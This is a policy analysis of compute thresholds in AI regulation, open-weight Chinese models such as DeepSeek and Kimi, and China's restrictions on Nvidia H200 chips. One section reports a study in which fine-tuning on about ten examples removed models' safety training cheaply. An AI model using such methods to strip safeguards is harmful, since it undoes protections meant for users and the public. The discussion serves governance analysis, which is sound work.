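The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then the European Union had adopted the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. In September 2025, California used the order's 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

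| Law | Threshold | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety testing, measures against serious risks, incident reports | In force, with these duties since August 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 FLOP, closed models only | A licence to export the weights | Never enforced, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
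| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| China's draft export list | 10^26 operations, or either of two other criteria | A licence to export the technology | Published in October 2026 for comment until 15 November |

Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category, for example because of its test results or its number of business users. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes a much lower figure in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. General-purpose models carry lighter duties, mostly documentation. The Act spares open-weight developers some of that documentation,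 but not if their model poses systemic risk, so publishing the weights does not free a large model from the EU's rules.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. It exempted all open-weight models because officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreign buyers could download something better. American officials had thus more or less accepted the diffusion claim. A strong enough open release from China would have ended the controls on weaker American models. Washington never enforced the rule, so these exemptions were never tested in practice.

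### Which Chinese models cross a threshold?

DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 used only about 5% as much compute as V3's final run, so R1 is also well below the threshold. In early 2025 this looked like a serious embarrassment for the EU AI Act, which was less than a year old. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that EU policymakers were considering changes, possibly including a new threshold, but the threshold has not changed.

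The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP did not cover the models that made DeepSeek famous, but it probably covers some later Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3% below the threshold. That estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which the EU counts. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 passes the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than it used for K2.

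None of these models comes near California's threshold of 10^26 operations. V3 used about a thirtieth of that amount, and K3 used about a fifth if Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. K3 would have needed roughly 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro, to reach 10^26 in its main training phase. K3 is a harder case for defenders of thresholds than V3, because it was probably far below the threshold yet ranked third in the world on a general index of ability when it came out. Moonshot may have used a great deal of extra compute on reinforcement learning, but that would have to be several times the compute of the main training run for K3 to reach the threshold.

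### Training below the threshold

V3 stayed below the EU's threshold because DeepSeek trained it efficiently, and it would have stayed below even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. Open release helps other developers stay below the threshold only indirectly. A lab that publishes its weights usually also publishes a technical report with methods others can use, though it could publish the report without the weights.

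A fixed compute threshold misses more models with a given ability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 would take about 7 × 10^23 by December 2026.

Several critics of thresholds start from this trend. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU's thresholds depart from the principle that laws should not favour one technology over another, and that they may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, warns that definitions based on FLOP may become outdated as new model designs make training more efficient. Before DeepSeek was famous, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute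 and risk is uncertain and changes fast, and that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. She still wanted governments to consider compute, but preferred thresholds that change as the field does and take other measures of risk into account.

van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, cites DeepSeek as a model that was better without being bigger, and argues that a focus on compute overlooks how AI systems affect people. The second point is sound, since a simple program that screens job applicants can do harm with hardly any compute. The DeepSeek example is less apt. V3 was bigger than Meta's largest Llama model in total parameters but smaller in training compute, the measure that the law uses, which makes it a good example of how badly the common measures of size can disagree.

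### Adding ability after training

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine ways to improve a model without a large training run, which they treat as loopholes in laws based on training compute. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it a little more on selected examples. It can reuse what another model has learned, through distillation or by using an older model to guide the early training of a new one. It can enlarge a trained model, so that the new parameters start from useful values instead of random ones. It can also give a model more compute for each answer without changing its weights.

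Martens (2025), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, considers this shift general. He argues that by mid-2024 developers were gaining less and less from larger initial training runs, and had begun to move towards cheaper fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Most FLOP estimates measure the initial run, so on his account they now capture less of what makes a model good. He may have generalised too early, since V4-Pro's main training phase took three times as much compute as V3's.

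The laws close part of this gap. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and the EU says its figure includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment. If DeepSeek had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1, the extra would have counted. But neither law counts the compute used to train a teacher model towards its student's total.

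DeepSeek showed how much this omission can matter when it released R1. On the same day, it published six smaller models, made by training open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice, that version's extra training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Open release made a difference here because DeepSeek started from models whose weights Alibaba and Meta had published, and anyone else could now do the same with R1.

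Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues that undid the safety training of commercial and open models with as few as ten examples. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cost less than $0.20. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning V3 for five passes over ten examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, which is a hundred million times less and too little for any workable threshold to cover.

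Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that restricting open models would not solve the problem, because the same attack works on closed ones. He would prefer governments to build safeguards into the chips. But the two cases differ more than he suggests, because OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer submits for fine-tuning and close the account, while DeepSeek can do neither for a customer who runs its model on a private server.

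### Downloading a finished model

Open release is the only way people can use a strong model without training it themselves or renting it from its developer. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* treats this as the main lesson of V3 and R1, because their free weights changed who could have such a model. Someone who downloads the weights uses no training compute, so a compute threshold places no duties on them.

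A government can cut off access to a closed model after its release, as a recent American case shows. In June 2026, the US government ordered that foreigners be denied access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, after the company added safeguards. Had Anthropic published the weights, the order could not have cut off access, because other people would already have had copies on their own computers.

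The strongest part of the diffusion claim is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but this also gives governments a reason to want thresholds. The last chance to find a dangerous ability and fix it is before release, which is when a threshold requires the developer to look for one. A company that sells access can still repair its model if users find a problem that its tests missed, whereas a company that publishes weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

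The developer of an open-weight model may be out of a regulator's reach. The EU can impose legal obligations on a Chinese lab that offers its model in Europe, and can fine it, but it cannot make the lab delay a release in China. Once the weights are on a public website, Europeans can download them. A threshold set in one jurisdiction therefore works poorly against a company that doesn't want offices or customers there.

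### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of this approach. They accept that compute is a crude measure, but its main advantages are that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Safety tests can assess a model far better, but only once it exists, and they are expensive, so somebody has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test. They therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny. They also want regulators to revise the threshold as technology changes, and to use other measures before deciding what precautions a developer must take.

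On this view, V3 was only a minor failure of the threshold. When DeepSeek trained it, American companies had already used more compute to build models about as good, so regulators could examine those to learn what such a model could do. A threshold of this kind is meant to identify the developers likely to reach a new ability first, and they usually have the most compute.

The filter gives governments some time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for it halves every eight months, another lab could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that time shrinks to about 15 months. In the meantime, governments and companies can repair vulnerable software or tighten controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

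Open release can greatly shorten this period. CAISI estimated in the spring of 2026 that DeepSeek was eight months behind the leading American developers. If a Chinese lab publishes a comparable model after eight months, everyone with enough chips to run it can use its capabilities, even though no small lab could yet train one. A regulator that planned on 15 to 27 months would have perhaps half the time it expected, or less.

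The defence that compute thresholds serve as a first filter works less well for K3 than for V3, because regulators would certainly have wanted to examine K3, and it would probably have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

That suggests lowering the threshold, but the growth in training compute, which Heim and Koessler put at about fourfold a year, is a reason to raise it. At that rate, a company that trained its largest model with 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would use more than 3 × 10^26 by the end of 2026, and a rule meant for exceptional models would also cover ordinary commercial ones. If regulators care about the few most advanced models at any time, the threshold should rise. One threshold cannot also address a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, because it would have to fall as that ability took less compute to achieve.

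In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development, instead of regulating each model according to its training compute. A company could not escape regulation by training more efficiently or by improving a model afterwards, because its total spending would still be high. SB 53 partly takes this approach, reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a rule based on company size would have been a poor fit for DeepSeek in 2024, when it had few staff and modest sales.

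### What a downloaded model still needs

A copy of K3's weights is of little use without a large computer. At one byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, which in practice means five servers of eight chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the servers would cost $80 an hour, or about $700,000 a year. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would roughly halve the bill. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars to buy.

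This is a serious obstacle for a country that wants to give everyone access to a strong model. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the right chips. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers when demand for K3 exceeded its serving capacity. Taboga offers this as proof that good weights are not enough to run a large service. According to the Korean news site DigitalToday, the chief executive of Z.AI (Zhipu), Zhang Peng, told analysts that customers who had planned to run its open models on their own servers were gradually switching to its cloud service.

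The cost of running a model would not stop someone who wants to misuse it. A criminal looking for flaws in a bank's software may need only one copy for a few days, and renting five servers for three days would cost less than $6,000. Many smaller models don't need rented servers. Gomes points to free programs that run compressed open models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can notice how they are used. The need for chips is therefore a good answer to the claim that open models make export controls pointless, because those controls are about scale. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that open models undermine thresholds, because thresholds are meant to prevent harm that a single user could cause.

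Open release also shares only models that have already been trained, and each new generation needs another large training run. A model downloaded in July 2026 will be roughly as capable in July 2027, apart from what fine-tuning can add, while the leading labs will have trained better ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations at the conference in Shanghai that July, found that the most advanced Chinese training still relied largely on recent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Export controls could therefore delay an open model better than K3, even though they cannot undo K3's release.

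### Could Beijing stop the releases?

The supply of open models also depends on the Chinese government. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

Officials have considered a stricter policy. Three people told Reuters that the commerce ministry spent about a month in mid-2026 talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two said the talks covered both open and closed models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a separate report, also based on anonymous sources, that officials discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of weights while letting them use the models online. Chinese legal experts had suggested something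 similar in May, at a meeting described in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They proposed requiring a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. The most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

On 16 October the government published its draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, says it would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the conditions under which exporting a large model would need a licence. The model must meet one of three criteria:

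- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place among the world's ten best models on leading public tests at the time of export.

The compute criterion alone would probably not cover any Chinese model whose training is reasonably well documented. The drafters evidently knew that compute was not enough. A new model like K3 would need a licence because of its size and ranking, however little compute Moonshot had used, and a smaller, more efficient model would need one if it was good enough. This answers the objection to the EU's threshold based on V3, and it resembles the recommendations of Hooker and of Heim and Koessler, though its purpose is partly to keep Chinese technology from rivals. The weakness of a ranking is that it changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, and a developer cannot know where its model will rank before training is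 finished.

The draft would do little to restrict open release. According to the state news agency Xinhua, companies that publish AI technology as open source would get licences automatically, in most cases as soon as they applied. The rules would not cover technology that is already public. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services, because the ministry does not regard that as exporting the model. Companies must already register before they export anything on the list. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release of some of its models.

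In its published answers to reporters, the ministry said one reason for the new rules was the risk of AI getting out of control or spreading improperly. It exempted what is already public, accepting that nobody can take back a released model. But a licence requirement makes sense only if a government can still prevent the next release. Beijing therefore seems to agree with Chen that open source is irreversible, but not with the South China Morning Post that it is unstoppable. An automatic licence changes little for now, but officials could later refuse some applications without a new law.

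It is hard to predict whether Chinese models will stay open. Xi Jinping praised open source in his speech in Shanghai, but Webster points out that Xi also asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and sees an unresolved conflict between the two in Chinese policy. Openness has brought China foreign users and goodwill. Webster thinks the models' growing skill at cyberattacks could well lead to a clampdown. He considers a threat to the Communist Party's rule an unlikely reason for one, because the state already monitors the internet so closely. Chinese lab leaders told the Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models, but it suspects that the consensus in favour of openness may be less durable than they believe.

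Companies can also stop releasing their weights on their own. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and kept its weights private, although earlier Qwen models were among the most popular open models in the world. Zhang Peng has said that Z.AI no longer needs open source to become known abroad. Webster's account suggests that the chip shortage may have held back this change, because a lab that publishes its weights lets other companies supply the chips. If Chinese labs had enough chips to serve everyone themselves, they would have less reason to give their best models away.

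### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also make an open model safer without limiting compute. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

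Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data suits open models better than the usual safeguard, which is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Training on a few examples can undo the refusals, because the model still has the knowledge. If the knowledge was left out, somebody has to find suitable material and teach it to the model, which takes more skill and more chips.

The effect was small, however. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking, even without the material. Much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers.

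## Does the Chinese government act as if advanced chips did not matter?

The Chinese government acts as if advanced chips matter a great deal. It spends heavily on making them, has reportedly asked Washington for a component they need, and threatens to retaliate when the United States restricts supply. But it has also stopped Chinese companies from buying most of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell them. It is probably accepting a shortage now to build an industry that no foreign country can cut off, rather than showing confidence that China can already do without those chips.

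### Complaints, requests and money

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, raised the chip shortage at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, less than five months after Wang Yi had boasted of breakthroughs under blockade. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) quotes Li describing "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck. According to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2025), he did not name the United States, and he mentioned chips alongside limits on the exchange of talent, so he may have meant a worldwide shortage as well as China's own. Even so, a government that believed algorithms had replaced chips would have had little reason to raise the subject.

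On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. This memory is a stack of chips that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data very quickly. Malay Mail's *China wants US to ease AI chip restrictions before possible Trump-Xi summit* (2025) says that Beijing was concerned because the controls made it harder for Huawei and others to develop AI chips. UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips* says that Vice Premier He Lifeng's team raised the matter in some of that summer's three rounds of trade talks.

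The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither government confirmed it. If it is right, China asked for a part that would help it make its own chips, rather than finished Nvidia chips. One insider called the idea "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker.

The government has also invested heavily in chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding under a programme that began in 2014, almost three times the $52.7 billion in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. China aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by the end of 2025 but reached only about 30%.

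The programme started eight years before the American controls, so the controls did not cause it. But CSIS argues that they helped it by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic products. The companies had long resisted official pressure to do so because foreign products were better. Once Washington could cut off their foreign supplies, buying Chinese reduced their risk. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10–15% before the controls tightened to 35% in 2025.

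Chinese ministries also protested against the rule on foreign data centres on 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced it. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and said it undermined the rights of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry complained of interference in normal trade and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. On 4 June, a few days after Washington moved to close another loophole, the commerce ministry had also complained of damage to Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

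Officials did not call the rules futile in any of these statements. This is only weak evidence that they feared the rules, because a ministry that wants a rule withdrawn is unlikely to call it harmless. The threat of countermeasures is slightly stronger evidence, since retaliation would probably hurt China too.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, said in June that attempts to contain China were unlikely to work and might speed up its technological progress, but also that continued interest in advanced chips reflected strong commercial needs. His comments appeared in a Global Times article that the trade promotion body CCPIT republished as *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China from accessing advanced AI chips* (2026).

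### Turning Nvidia's chips away

Five days after Li's speech, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Washington had just agreed to let the company sell again. The regulator asked about possible tracking and remote shutdown functions, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions.

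Around the same time, officials sent companies notices discouraging them from buying the H20. According to a Bloomberg report of 12 August 2025, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the notices discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work and did not amount to a ban. In some notices, officials asked companies why they needed an H20 when they could buy a Chinese chip. Avoiding the H20 could be expensive, since some Biden administration officials had estimated, when the administration was considering a ban on the chip, that a ban would make it three to six times as expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models.

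China gave up more by restricting the H200, because it is about six times as powerful as the H20 and much better for training. On 13 January 2026, BIS issued the rule allowing case-by-case sales of the chip, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The same day, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. That week, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. MEXC's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report, quotes a source who called this "basically a ban for now".

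Chinese companies clearly wanted the chip. They had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or roughly $54 billion worth.

Beijing then loosened its position but did not open the market. On 28 January, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. But The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* cited a source who said the conditions were so restrictive that companies were not placing orders. By mid-May, no H200s had been sold to Chinese companies, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

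In July the Chinese government told selected companies, including DeepSeek, that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips if they explained why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Analysts saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US official, still called the shipments "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what Washington would allow them. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

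In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and had not yet been approved to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That would be 30 times as many H-series chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in the summer.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. At that price, the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion. Other sellers may have supplied some of the chips, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sales, but the stockpile may also be much smaller than the two people said.

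Prices give a better idea of how scarce the chips were on the mainland. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

### Why would Beijing refuse chips its companies want?

Chinese officials gave no public reason for restricting the H200, so outsiders have to infer one. The three main explanations predict different behaviour.

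| If Beijing believes that... | it should treat the H200 like this | and foreign memory like this |
|---|---|---|
| foreign chips are unnecessary | let companies choose, or ban it with no exceptions | show little interest |
| a shortage now is worth it to build domestic supply | admit small numbers for work that Chinese chips do badly | try to get it, since Chinese chips need it |
| refusing chips will win concessions | hold back before talks, then buy when Washington gives something up | ask for it as one of the concessions |

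A Brookings commentary offers some support for the idea that China does not need foreign chips. It notes that DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei's chips, and cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks domestic chips can meet the needs of both Chinese AI companies and the military. But it also says that limits on compute have left Chinese models months behind. Beijing's exceptions are also hard to explain if China does not need foreign chips. AsiaOne cites a report that officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for inference. That division would make sense if officials thought Chinese chips were not yet good enough for training.

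Some state institutions want the chips too. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought Nvidia H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). One purchase is weak evidence about national policy, but it is some evidence against the claim that the military can do without Nvidia.

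The bargaining explanation has more in its favour. In January, Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said Beijing was testing what larger concessions it could get. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing believed Washington was desperate to sell. The events of 2025 fit this view, because China turned down the H20 in August and Washington offered a much stronger chip in December. Whether the refusal caused the better offer is unknown.

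Later events fit this explanation less well. Brookings cites the US trade representative as saying that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. China's restrictions outlasted the meeting, and when Beijing eased them in July, the experts Feng quoted pointed to China's own shortage rather than to US concessions.

A deliberate, temporary shortage explains more of the record, including the small allowances for training, the reported request for memory and the pressure to keep chips off the mainland. In August 2025, Lennart Heim, then at RAND, described a similar policy towards the H20. He thought Beijing wanted a "captive market" large enough to absorb everything Huawei could make, with imports covering the remaining demand.

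Brookings compares this with China's treatment of bank cards. In the early 2000s the authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, although their networks were better than China's UnionPay. Merchants put up with worse service while UnionPay improved. Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction until 2024, by which time UnionPay was just as good. The comparison is encouraging for Beijing, but card payments change slowly, while Huawei has to catch up with a company that keeps bringing out better chips.

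A serious objection to this explanation is that Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make, so keeping the H200 out does not increase its sales today. If Beijing were only protecting Huawei's market, it could let in enough Nvidia chips to meet the demand Huawei can't, as Heim expected. But in November 2026 Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, while DeepSeek was limiting its free users because it lacked computing power.

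Triolo argues that large H200 purchases would weaken Chinese developers' incentive to adapt their software to local hardware. Huawei will need customers whose software runs on its chips when it makes more of them. Distrust of Washington probably also plays a part. Washington allowed H20 sales, stopped them and allowed them again within about four months of 2025, and a lab that builds its work around the H200 could lose its supply in the same way.

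Even within the chip industry, some people think the policy goes too far. Wei Shaojun is vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies that benefit when Nvidia stays out of China. Yet he said that imports of advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China. MERICS analyst Wendy Chang called Beijing's approvals a "reality check" for its chip ambitions.

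### What this means for the backfire claim

If Beijing is accepting a shortage to build domestic supply, its policy fits the weak form of the backfire claim better than the strong one. The strong form holds that the controls achieved nothing, in which case Chinese labs would lose nothing by going without Nvidia's chips. The weak form allows for some bad years before China gains an advantage. The government is betting on that later gain by turning away chips its own labs want.

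The policy also makes it harder to judge the American controls. From January 2026, Beijing caused part of China's shortage of training chips, so defenders of the controls cannot attribute all of it to them. Nor can Chinese critics attribute the growth of domestic chipmakers to American pressure alone, because although the controls may have started the move to Chinese chips, Beijing now has to enforce it. Once Washington agreed to relax its rules, Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s. Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, and MERICS reports that security reviews in Washington delayed some exports, but the Chinese government was the main barrier to the purchases.

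Two developments would count against the idea of a deliberate shortage. If Beijing let in hundreds of thousands of H200s soon after Washington relaxed its memory controls, without requiring buyers to take Chinese chips too, bargaining would seem the better explanation. If it refused foreign chips even for the most demanding training runs, officials might believe that China no longer needed them, or might care more about security than about AI.

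Beijing may be pursuing this policy and still be wrong about its results, which would count against the weak backfire claim. Market share is a poor measure of those results. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. But if China buys 80 foreign chips and 20 Chinese ones, then cuts its foreign purchases to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 50% even though China buys no more Chinese chips than before.

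Output is a better measure. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. If it stays near that level over the next few years while Chinese labs fall further behind, the sacrifice will not have been worthwhile. Huawei says that by 2031 chips built with its LogicFolding design will match the performance of 1.4-nanometre chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Huawei would still have to make them in very large numbers.
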